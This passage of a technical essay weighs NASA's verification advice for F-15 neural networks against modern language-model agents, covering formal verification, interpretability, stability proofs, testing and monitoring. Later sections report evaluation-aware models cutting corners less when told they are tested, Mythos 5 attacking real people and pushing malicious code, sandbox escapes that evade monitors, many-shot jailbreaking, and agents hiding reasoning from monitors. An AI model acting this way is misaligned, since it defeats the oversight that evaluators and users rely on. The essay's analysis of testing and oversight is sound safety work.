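A Lipschitz constant could supply that guarantee in theory, but the simplest way to calculate one for a deep network is to multiply the constants of its layers. If a network has 16 layers and each can at most triple a change, the product is 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, so a change of 1/255 in the input could move the output by up to 169,000. If the scores for "runway" and "no runway" differ by only 10, this bound can't rule out a changed answer. The true effect is usually far smaller, because the change that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most.

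### Proving properties of ACAS Xu

Formal verification of neural networks tries to get tighter limits by proving a stated property for a particular region of inputs. Much of the early work used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers replaced a very large lookup table with neural networks, as NASA did on the F-15. ACAS Xu uses 45 networks, each with 300 hidden neurons in six layers. The five inputs to each network are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

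Engineers can write precise requirements because the network has so few inputs, all of them physical quantities. One requirement is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

The neurons in these networks use a function called ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Fixing each neuron as either on (positive) or off (zero) turns the whole network into a linear formula that ordinary algebra can handle. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off. In 2017, Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that avoids checking most of them by splitting a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. It proved the requirement about an approaching aircraft for 42 of the 45 networks, and found inputs for which some networks broke other properties. Some checks took days and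 some never finished.

The best tools now mostly use bound propagation, which follows a whole range of inputs through the network layer by layer. Here is a network with two ReLU neurons and an input x between −1 and 1:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the method gives an upper bound of 2 for y. This bound is correct but loose, because the two neurons are never on together and y never exceeds 1.

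A better method tracks how each neuron depends on x. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. The first neuron is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 and the second at most (1 − x)/2. When the tool adds these bounds, the x's cancel and leave y ≤ 1, the exact answer.

In larger networks, the calculated limits usually remain somewhat loose. The tool then divides the input range into pieces, or treats a neuron's on and off cases separately, and calculates new limits for each part. It also searches for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. The check ends when the tool has proved the property for every part, found a counterexample or run out of time.

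### What the tools can prove in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on the same problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%) of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows its results on five sets of networks.

| Networks | Weights per network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
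| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Controller for a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| VGG-16, which classifies photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

Three tools settled every ACAS Xu problem within the time limit of 116 seconds per problem. Formal verification is therefore practical for networks like the F-15's. It can also do more than the 2002 report asked for, because a proof covers the inputs between test points. The F-15 network used the tanh function, which α,β-CROWN also supports.

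VGG-16 was the largest network, comparable in size to one that might be used to detect runways. But each of the 18 proofs about it covers only small changes to one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel. A runway network would need a separate proof for every picture it will receive, and nobody can list those pictures in advance.

Changes in the real world are also much larger than the ones these tools handle. In one set of 100 problems, the camera moves or turns in front of an indoor object. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of them, but the ranges were of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre for movement and a few ten-thousandths of a degree for rotation, while an aircraft on approach covers dozens of metres every second.

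The taxiing controller shows a way to cover larger changes. It steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images, and its developers connected it to a second network that generates those images. The combined network takes as inputs the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Tools can therefore prove properties for a range of aircraft positions instead of a range of pixel values, and nine tools settled all 60 problems. This is the most promising approach for a runway detector, but the proofs cover only images the second network can generate. Engineers still need evidence that those images match what a real camera would record.

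Provable networks also tend to be less accurate. One network in the competition, trained specifically to make proofs easier, classified 57% of small photographs correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer would stay correct under changes of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255 for only 35% of the photographs. For changes of up to 2 steps, the figures for a similar network were 84% and 66%. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of the same photographs correctly. Consistent behaviour would not make a landing system acceptable if it missed many runways.

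### Can engineers trust the tools?

A proof can be wrong if the program that produced it has errors. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. Agate had 955 such results, and its developer attributes part of its poor performance to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, had none. Its developers wrote it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

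A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's result deserves caution because the people who set these problems had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof would rarely be caught. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other problems.

Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that another program can check. This would greatly help a certification authority, because a proof checker can be much simpler than the tool that finds the proof.

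Rounding is another difficulty. Many verification methods assume exact numbers, but computers round, so an output very close to a limit may fall on one side of it in the proof and on the other in the aircraft. In an appendix, Schumann warned engineers to check the accuracy of built-in mathematical functions, after one such library went wrong on a Lego computer. This advice applies fully to deep and general-purpose models, and it matters more now that developers often store weights at much lower precision for use than during training. Agogino and colleagues ask for evidence about both the trained model and the executable version made from it.

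### Language models and the missing property

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify because they multiply together values from different parts of the input. The two transformers in the competition had simplified designs and only two or three layers, and they classified only about 60% of small photographs correctly.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method for checking a much larger network. The method tests whether GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, will keep predicting the same next token when the numbers that represent its input change slightly. Some of the method's limits were too narrow, so it multiplies them by a safety factor. With a factor of 2, comparisons with sampled changes and deliberate attacks found no further errors in 450 cases. However, at one size of change, the method could certify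 only 40% of cases with this factor, compared with 54% with a factor of 1.5.

That is useful testing, but not a proof like those for ACAS Xu, because the safety factor is based on a search that failed to find errors. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has nearly 13,000 times as many weights.

The changes these tools consider are also a poor match for language. Slightly shifting the numbers that represent a word usually gives numbers that correspond to no word. The competition's sentence classifiers handle this better. Their designers reworded each sentence in several ways, used a language model to turn all the versions into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around them. A tool then had to prove that a small network would classify everything in the box correctly. One of the two networks was trained on a data set about whether people are asking a chatbot if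 it is human, the other on medical questions. In 662 of the 1,080 cases, the tools found a point in the box that the network classified incorrectly. That point may not correspond to any real sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. The proofs also do not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

A proof also needs a precisely stated property, which faster tools would not supply. ACAS Xu has properties about distance and speed. Aircraft maintenance networks in the competition had to satisfy monotonicity, meaning that the predicted remaining life of a part must move in the right direction as its measured condition changes. Agogino and colleagues recommend formal specification and checking as evidence, and describe FRET, a tool that helps engineers translate requirements from restricted English into logic.

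Without defining a runway, engineers can at least require a runway detector to give the same answer when the pixels change slightly. However, a network that puts the runway in the wrong place every time could also meet this requirement. For an agent, even a simple requirement such as "do not delete files the user still needs" can't be written as a formula, because the text given to the model doesn't determine which files those are.

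Engineers can therefore still achieve the purpose of NASA's sensitivity analysis for the runway network, with proofs around chosen images and searches for adversarial examples as the new evidence. The recommendation fails for an agent because engineers can use derivatives to find some bad inputs but have no way to show that none remain. They can still prove properties of a small filter that screens the agent's requests, but those proofs don't cover the agent itself.

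### Rules extracted from the F-15's learning network

When proof isn't feasible, a reviewer can still try to understand what a network has learned. NASA paid its contractors to try this on Dynamic Cell Structure, the F-15 network that learned in flight. In *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, Darrah, Taylor and Skias describe a program that turns the network's map into if-then rules.

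The program sorts the training data by the point on the map nearest to each record. For each point, it finds the lowest and highest value of every input among its records, and does the same for the outputs. These ranges become a rule. One of the rules from simulated flight data, with the numbers rounded, reads:

- If the Mach number is between 0.739 and 0.774, the altitude between 20,271 and 21,234 feet, the angle of attack between 2.15 and 2.46 degrees and the sideslip between −0.079 and 0.004 degrees,
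- then the value for the change of pitching moment with angle of attack is between 0.346 and 0.409.

A reviewer can compare these ranges with the written requirements. For example, if a programmer starts the network with two points at zero, which Darrah and colleagues consider plausible, the rules might include a Mach number and altitude of zero. The reviewer would notice that these values are far outside the flight envelope. Reviewers can also compare neighbouring rules to check whether the outputs change smoothly from one region to the next.

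Another oddity is that all three printed flight rules give exactly zero for the effect of the stabilator on pitching moment, although a stabilator's main job is to change the pitch. On the F-15 this network stored corrections to the baseline, so a zero could mean that no correction was needed, but it could also mean that the estimate was missing. A reviewer reading the rules would know to ask, which would be hard to do from a list of weights.

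The rules only approximate the network. Darrah and colleagues tested them on a standard set of measurements of 150 iris flowers, where the task is to name the species. The rules gave the same answer as the network for 82% of the flowers. One cause of the mismatch is that each region of the map is a many-sided shape, while each rule describes a box, and boxes can overlap or leave gaps. The printed flight rules have a gap at Mach 0.774, where one rule stops just below that speed and the next starts just above it.

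More exact rules would describe the true shapes, but Darrah and colleagues warn that these could be no easier to understand than the weights. They had also not yet worked out how to measure accuracy on flight data. Because the network kept learning, a set of rules described it only as it was when they were extracted.

For the F-15, rule extraction is therefore useful for finding mistakes but weak evidence that there are none. The method as written does not apply to a deep network, because a rule for the runway detector would need a range for every pixel value, and nobody could picture the images it described.

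### Reading the neurons of a language model

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have the same aim as the F-15 contractors. They look for parts of a language model whose meaning people can recognise, such as a neuron that responds to text about deleting files. For years, the standard view was that single neurons were poor candidates because each one mixes several unrelated concepts, so many researchers trained additional networks to separate the concepts.

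Two findings from late 2026 challenge that view. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable on their own, and estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

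This helps reviewers because they can interpret a neuron's activity more directly if it has one main function, and they have less reason to worry that a "deleting files" neuron is really responding to something else. But such a neuron may have other functions too, and in a model with a million neurons, the remaining 10% would be 100,000 neurons without a main function. People also usually infer a neuron's function from examples that activate it, so they may not know what it does on unusual inputs, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

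Even a complete and correct list of what each neuron does would not describe the model's behaviour, which also depends on how the neurons combine. In the two-neuron network used earlier to explain bound propagation, one neuron responds to positive inputs and the other to negative ones, but y never exceeds 1 because of how they combine. Anybody can work that out for two neurons, but nobody can do it for millions by reading a list. Likewise, an active "deleting files" neuron shows that the model is processing something about deletion, but not whether the agent is about to delete a file or refuse to.

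Reviewers should therefore check how often an explanation predicts the network's output on new inputs, as Darrah and colleagues did with their rules. They can also switch a neuron off and see whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* tries to establish that a finding about one input also holds for inputs close to it, though only for small changes and much smaller models.

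Interpretability can thus serve the purpose of rule extraction for a general-purpose model by suggesting what to test. If a reviewer finds neurons that respond to passwords in files the agent was not asked to open, testers know which tasks to try next. The agent may still misuse a password even if the reviewer finds no such neurons, because the behaviour could depend on many neurons that each look harmless.

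## Stable physics, frozen weights and whether tests predict use

Engineers test and analyse a network on the ground to predict what it will do in service. This was reasonable for the F-15 because the aircraft obeys known equations of motion, the pre-trained network's weights could not change in flight, and the network had no way to tell a simulator from a real aircraft. A language model acting as an agent usually has fixed weights too, but they guarantee much less about its behaviour. Its environment does not follow known equations, and it can sometimes tell a test from real use.

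### Proving that learning settles down

For any algorithm that adapts in flight, engineers should verify a stability proof. Mackall and colleagues list the properties that the proof's Lyapunov function V, the energy-like quantity described earlier, must have:

- V is continuous and has continuous first partial derivatives.
- V is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else.
- V approaches infinity as the system moves infinitely far from the equilibrium.
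- V falls at every step, except at the equilibrium itself.

An algorithm that learns a single number shows how these conditions work. Suppose the number is a correction to one of the aircraft's derivatives, e is its current error, and each update removes a fraction g of that error:

eₖ₊₁ = (1 − g) eₖ

Take V = e². This is smooth, is zero only when the error is zero, and grows without limit, so only the last condition needs checking:

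Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ = (1 − g)² eₖ² − eₖ² = −g(2 − g) eₖ²

The change is negative if g is between 0 and 2. With g = 0.2, an error of 10 shrinks to 8, then 6.4, then 5.12, and V loses 36% at each step. V can't level off at 1, for instance, because any step that starts at 1 or higher lowers it by at least 0.36. The same argument rules out every other level above zero, so the error must approach zero. With g = 2.5, the error goes from 10 to −15 to 22.5 and keeps growing in size. Jacklin and colleagues describe the same trade-off in real controllers, where a higher learning gain tends to speed up learning but also makes it less stable.

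The example has an exact equation for the next error and a fixed correct value, but real sensors are noisy. If noise can add up to D to the error at each step, V is certain to fall only while the error is larger than D/g. With g = 0.2, the proof guarantees that the error will settle to within about 5D, not that it will reach zero. If the noise is unbounded, the proof doesn't limit the error.

A Lyapunov proof therefore needs a model of the system, an equilibrium and bounded disturbances. According to Jacklin and colleagues, such a proof can show that a learning system's errors will eventually stay within some limit, but not what that limit is or how long they will take to reach it. That is a serious gap for a damaged aircraft, which may need useful learning within a few seconds.

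Engineers can now train a neural network to serve as V. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao trained a controller and its Lyapunov function together. A separate program searched a chosen region for states that broke the conditions, and each one it found went into the training data, until the program could prove that none remained. Yang and colleagues did similar work in 2024, using α,β-CROWN to verify controllers for a pendulum and a simplified drone that moves in two dimensions. These proofs are an advance on what NASA had in 2002, but they still require equations for the pendulum or the drone.

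The pre-trained F-15 network does not adapt, so engineers would apply the stability proof to the control loop that uses its outputs. They can do the same for the runway network by treating the detector's error as a disturbance. If a controller removes a fifth of the measured sideways deviation at each step, and the detector's error never exceeds a metre, the aircraft settles to within about a metre of the centre line. But if the detector mistakes a taxiway for the runway, its error is far more than a metre and the proof no longer applies. The purpose of the recommendation still applies, because engineers need separate evidence that the detector's error stays within the limit.

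### Why an agent has no equilibrium

An agent that repairs software interacts with a user, websites and other programs, and nobody has an equation that predicts the user's next message. The user can also change the goal partway through, so there may be no fixed state for the agent to settle at. Disturbances have no useful bound either, since one sentence on a web page can divert the agent to a different task.

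The number of failing tests is not a good candidate for V, even though it is never negative and is zero when the work is done. A good repair often breaks several tests before it fixes them, so the number does not fall at every step. The agent could also get it to zero by deleting the tests.

Training error is another candidate for the Lyapunov function, which a glossary in the 2002 report describes as an objective that every learning step decreases until it reaches a local minimum. A language model's training error falls over time, but not at every step. Even a perfect proof based on training error would show only that training converges, and a model can converge on harmful behaviour. NASA's recommendation on stability proofs therefore fails for agents.

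### Why fixed weights made testing easier

Fixed weights let engineers calculate the expected output. Mackall and colleagues mention that the pre-trained network is also easier to verify than an online-learning one because it is feedforward, meaning that no connection carries an output back to an input. Its output therefore depends only on its present inputs.

An online-learning network's output also depends on what it has learned since it started. Jacklin and colleagues explain that this worried people in aviation because DO-178B, the software standard of the time, required software to behave in service as it had during testing. Current aviation standards still exclude learning during operation.

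They also report a reply from a researcher named Santhanam, who pointed out that adaptive software is deterministic, so it will behave in the same way if it starts in the same state and receives the same inputs. This answers the objection that learning software is inherently random, but it gives testers little practical help. At ten updates a second, a network that has been learning for ten minutes has processed 6,000 sets of inputs. To reproduce its state, a tester would need all of them in the right order, and no later flight will repeat them exactly.

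### How a frozen language model changes its behaviour

A language model normally has fixed weights during use, but it lacks the F-15 network's other advantage. Its input, called the context, includes the user's messages, any files it has opened, the results of its actions and each token it has already produced. The weights define a fixed function from the context to the probabilities of the next token, but the context grows throughout a task and can change the model's behaviour much as learning does.

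In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-3 to supply the last word of a passage. With the same weights, it was right 76.2% of the time without examples and 86.4% with a few worked examples in its context. The examples probably produced part of this gain by making the required format clear. But von Oswald and colleagues (2023) found that small transformers can process examples in a way that closely matches steps of a training algorithm, so the comparison with online learning has some basis in how these models work.

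The change can also be harmful. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil and colleagues filled the context with invented conversations in which an assistant answered harmful questions. The more conversations they included, up to several hundred, the more likely the models were to answer a harmful question. A tester who asked the same question in an empty context would have missed this effect.

Many agents also store notes from one task and read them in later ones. An agent might note that a supplier bills in dollars and keep applying this after the supplier switches to euros. These notes resemble the corrections that Dynamic Cell Structure stored by flight condition and recalled later. The difficulties that Jacklin and colleagues found with online learning apply here too, because the notes may never become correct, or may become correct too late.

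Tools change what a model's output does. A command to delete a folder is harmless text until somebody connects the model to a program that can run it. A search tool can return different pages from one day to the next, so the model may act differently on the same request.

Providers also replace models and the filters around them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model but have different safeguards. NASA's check that a network's weights are unchanged after loading could therefore find no difference between them, even though they handle many requests differently. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Fable blocks a high-risk cybersecurity request, a different model, Opus 4.8, responds, while Opus 5 does so for biology.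 In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, so after the update a different network would answer some requests.

An unchanged model can produce different text for an identical request. Models usually pick each token partly at random, but switching this off does not make them fully repeatable. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same request 1,000 times without random choice and received 80 different answers. The server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order in which it adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. Santhanam's point still holds, but the server's load is now one of the inputs, and most testers can neither see nor control it.

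The fixed-weights premise holds fully for a runway network that processes each image separately. A company that uses a language model to read invoices can make the premise mostly hold by keeping the same model version and instructions, and by starting each invoice with an empty context and no stored notes. It should repeat the tests if any of these change. The premise fails for a general-purpose agent because its long contexts, memory and tools change its behaviour, and removing them would make it less useful.

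### From desktop simulation to flight

NASA's engineers tested the flight control system on a series of increasingly realistic test beds. The table follows the list by Mackall and colleagues.

| Test bed | What is real | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batch simulation | Nothing, since models of the aircraft run on an ordinary workstation | Cheap functional tests that engineers can repeat after every change |
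| Simulator 1 | Some flight hardware | Tests with parts such as a cockpit and flight processors |
| Simulator 2 | Flight hardware and the redundant flight control computers | Checks of connections, timing and the effects of failures |
| Aircraft | The aircraft itself | Real sensors, control surfaces and wiring |

Engineers were to do as much testing as possible on the cheapest test bed, and to test thoroughly at each level before moving to the next. Each level replaces a modeled part of the system with the real one. Because the pre-trained network computes the same function at every level, a surprising result usually means that the model of the aircraft or its equipment was wrong.

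Low-level simulations can leave out important effects. Jacklin and colleagues give the example of a stuck rudder, which a linear model cannot represent because the failure adds a constant bias. They also recommend testing on the actual flight computer, since computers can differ in their numerical routines and exception handling.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar problem when they simulated Generation II, the F-15 controller whose network learned in flight. They fitted a simple equation to the aircraft's pitch response and compared it with a full simulation. The equation matched the simulation well for the undamaged aircraft. The match was worse for a damaged aircraft, the situation the adaptive controller was built for, even after the network had adapted. The estimated delay in the response also rose from 5 to 26 milliseconds.

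Gupta and colleagues also simulated sudden changes in how strongly the canards responded. The network noticeably reduced the resulting disturbance when the canards' response was reversed, but made little difference when their response was too strong. It did not noticeably change how the aircraft responded to the pilot afterwards, so they expected it not to affect the handling qualities.

The flight results were more mixed. In a 2007 NASA report, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe tests in which the flight control system held a stabilator still to imitate a jam, while pilots flew in formation with the network on and off. The network generally improved the pitch response, but the pilots also experienced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which a pilot's corrections get out of step with the aircraft and keep it rocking from side to side. These results are consistent with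 the simulation by Gupta and colleagues, which covered a different failure and only pitch, but they show why a good result for one failure should not reassure engineers about another.

Bosworth reported a second set of flights in 2008, in which the team made the aircraft less stable in pitch. The network improved the stability margins and brought the aircraft's response closer to the intended one. However, the flights also showed that the network kept changing as the pilot continued to manoeuvre. Bosworth concluded that its convergence, which a stability proof is meant to address, needed improvement.

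The advice to work up through more realistic tests applies fully to the F-15. It also suits the runway network. Engineers could start with generated images, continue with recorded video, and then run the network on a real aircraft without letting it steer. As with the taxiing controller, the generated images have to match the camera's, so only the purpose of the early tests carries over.

### Models that recognise a test

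Realistic test beds are useful only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. The F-15 network's eight inputs contain nothing that would identify a simulator, but other software can detect a test if somebody programs it to. Volkswagen's diesel cars used readings such as speed and steering position to detect official emissions tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

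Investigators could look for the code that did this, but a language model may have no such code, because it can learn from its training data what tests tend to look like. An invented company name or a password left in an obvious place may be enough for it to detect a test.

Recent models often raise the possibility that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents findings from its testing of models before release. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The figure does not show how often the model concluded that it was being evaluated, or whether it behaved differently in those runs.

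Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the company used interpretability tools to examine transcripts from its automated audits. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this appeared to shape a significant choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that such awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety, but cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changes, or in which direction. The criticism is fair because a model that recognises a test could become more careful, more reckless or more talkative.

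*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured the change directly, using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a test of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took a shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This is better evidence than a count of suspicious remarks, because only one sentence in the prompt changed. But peralice calls the work tentative, chose the prompt change that had been most revealing in earlier experiments, and tested it on a single artificial task. The experiment therefore shows that the effect can be large, but does not establish how common it is.

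Such an effect could make test results very misleading. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1% of tasks when it does not suspect a test, and in none when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of test tasks but only 20% of real ones, its harm rate will be 0.04% in testing and 0.8% in use. Running more tests would make the 0.04% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate in use.

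It is also hard to know why a model's results have improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack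 would harm real people, so mistaken belief does not fully explain its behaviour.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This makes sense, because the model may reason the same way in real use. Good behaviour in a recognisable test is weaker evidence. Simulated tests can therefore find an agent's faults but can't establish how often it will fail in use, so only the purpose of NASA's advice carries over.

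### Gathering evidence from real use

Developers can recover some of the lost evidence through staged deployment, in which they introduce a system gradually and check its work on real tasks. NASA did this with the F-15 in 1999, when the team recorded the pre-trained network's outputs before letting the controller use them. A company could similarly let an agent suggest replies while employees continue to write the ones customers receive. It could then let the agent answer a few customers itself, with an employee reviewing each reply, and expand its use if the results are good.

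The tasks are real, so the company no longer has to assume that an artificial test resembles them. If reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen tasks and find no harm, the 3/n limit puts the harm rate below 0.1%, provided they can recognise harm. But the limit applies only to that stage. Early customers may ask easier questions than later ones, and an agent that can issue refunds can cause harm that one limited to drafting replies cannot. The agent may also behave better while employees are reviewing its work, so the company should be cautious about ending the reviews.

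Monitoring during use can catch problems that earlier stages missed. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes it as one part of oversight, along with auditing models before deployment and investigating incidents afterwards. A monitor, often another AI model, examines an agent's actions and written reasoning. When it detects something suspicious, it can trigger automatic safeguards or a human review, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains. If developers can detect harmful actions in time to stop them, they don't have to predict every one in advance.

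But monitors do miss harmful actions. In AISI's tests, researchers instructed models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, so the results don't show how often the released model would escape in normal use.

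Reading the model's reasoning as well should help, but models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down. GPT-6 Astra did this on mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best model. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that these trends will reverse by themselves. Developers who rely on a monitor should therefore remeasure how much it catches whenever they change the model.

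## Estimating the network's confidence while it runs

On the F-15, NASA monitored how large the numerical error in the network's output was likely to be at that moment. *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, by Gupta and Schumann, describes a program called the confidence tool, which calculates an error bar around the output during flight. A wide bar means the output may be far from the correct value. Estimating this error is a narrower check than the monitoring AI developers use to detect harmful actions.

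The tool was developed for online learning. Engineers can't test in advance what a network will learn from damage nobody has seen before, so they use the tool to keep calculating how uncertain the network's output is, given the data.

### How the tool calculates an error bar

Training ends with one set of weights, although slightly different weights might fit the noisy data almost as well. The tool treats the weights as uncertain, works out how much the output would vary across the plausible sets, and adds the noise in the measurements. If both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the variance of the output is:

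σ² = σₙ² + gᵀA⁻¹g

Here σₙ² is the variance of the measurement noise, g lists the output's derivative with respect to each weight, and A is the Hessian of the training error. The training error here is the sum of the squared errors divided by 2σₙ², plus a small penalty on large weights. This standard formula comes from Christopher Bishop's textbook on neural networks, which Gupta and colleagues cite.

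When the training error rises steeply around the trained weights, the data constrain those weights tightly, so the inverse of the Hessian, A⁻¹, is small. The second term is therefore large when the output depends heavily on weights that the data barely constrain. The correct value should lie within 1.96σ of the output 95% of the time.

A straight line, y = w₀ + w₁x, is the simplest example with two weights. Suppose engineers fit it to 50 records, half at x = −1 and half at x = 1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The derivatives of y with respect to w₀ and w₁ are 1 and x. Without the penalty, the Hessian has 5,000 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, so the second term is (1 + x²)/5,000.

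| Input x | Variance from noise | Variance from weights | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | ±0.20 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | ±0.20 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0202 | ±0.34 |

Between the data points, nearly all the uncertainty comes from noise. Far outside them, a small error in the slope has a large effect, and the interval is about 70% wider.

The Generation II network on the F-15 was a Sigma-Pi network, which multiplies simple functions of the inputs together and adds up the products, each with its own weight. Its output is therefore linear in the weights, like the straight line, so the formula is exact if the assumptions about noise hold. The tool also handled networks with one hidden layer, for which the formula is an approximation that works only close to the trained weights.

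### What simulated failures showed

Gupta and Schumann ran three simulations in which the pilot gave a command after 1.5 seconds. With an undamaged aircraft, the network made a small correction, and the error bar widened during adaptation and then narrowed. In the other two runs, a control surface stuck at the same moment as the command, at a different angle in each run. The network had to make much larger corrections, with much wider error bars. In the worse case, the aircraft was already close to its stability limit, and the network's output swung in large waves within very wide error bars.

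Gupta and colleagues simulated a canard failure at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. The pilot moved the stick one way and then the other, which exposed the failure and made the network adapt. The band was narrow before the failure and widened sharply after it. It had narrowed considerably by the later stick movements, although the network was still adapting.

*Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (Jacklin, 2006) plots the tool's output next to the controller's errors after a two-degree failure of the left stabilator, and marks high confidence alongside small errors.

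These results are good evidence that the band reacts when something goes wrong, but weak evidence that it has the right width, because nobody counted how often the correct value fell inside it. Engineers could check the width by simulating 1,000 different failures and seeing whether the correct value falls inside the 95% band in about 950 of them.

Even a correctly sized band leaves one output in twenty outside it. Jacklin and colleagues suggested that a modified version of the tool could guarantee the network's maximum error for certification. That would require different mathematics, because a normal distribution has no maximum. The Lipschitz bounds of Hull and colleagues are closer to what a certifier would need.

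Jacklin and colleagues also propose a more modest use, switching learning on and off, which could stop a network from fitting itself to sensor noise once the aircraft is flying well. The tool's results can also go to whoever is planning the flight. *Performance Monitoring and Assessment of Neuro-Adaptive Controllers for Aerospace Applications*, by Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, explains that on the F-15 this was the pilot. On an autonomous aircraft, it could be a program.

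### Narrow bars around wrong outputs

The formula assumes that the data describe the aircraft being flown, but the pre-trained network's data described one with square nozzles. Those data were consistent with one another, so they could still have produced a narrow error bar around the wrong pitch derivative.

Jacklin and colleagues also point out that the tool cannot distinguish a local minimum from the global one. The Hessian describes only how the error curves near the current weights, and that curvature can be steep even at a local minimum that is not the global one.

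With tanh neurons, the error bar may also stop widening outside the training data. For example, a network might have a single neuron, y = v tanh(wx), with both weights equal to 1 and training data between −2 and 2. The derivatives with respect to v and w are tanh(wx) and vx(1 − tanh²(wx)). At x = 3 they are about 0.995 and 0.030, and at x = 10 they are about 1 and 0. The error bar is therefore almost the same at 10 as at 3, and it stays the same at 1,000. If the true function rises without limit, so does the network's error, but the error bar stays almost constant.

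NASA's recommendation assumes that the error bar widens when the network's output becomes less reliable. This is reasonable for the small F-15 network as long as clamping keeps the inputs within the range of the training data, and under that condition the recommendation applies in full. Because the assumption depends on these input limits, the error bar can't replace them.

### Too many weights for the Hessian

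The tool needs the whole Hessian, which has as many entries as the square of the number of weights. The table shows how much memory the Hessian takes at four bytes per entry.

| Network | Weights | Entries in the Hessian | Memory |
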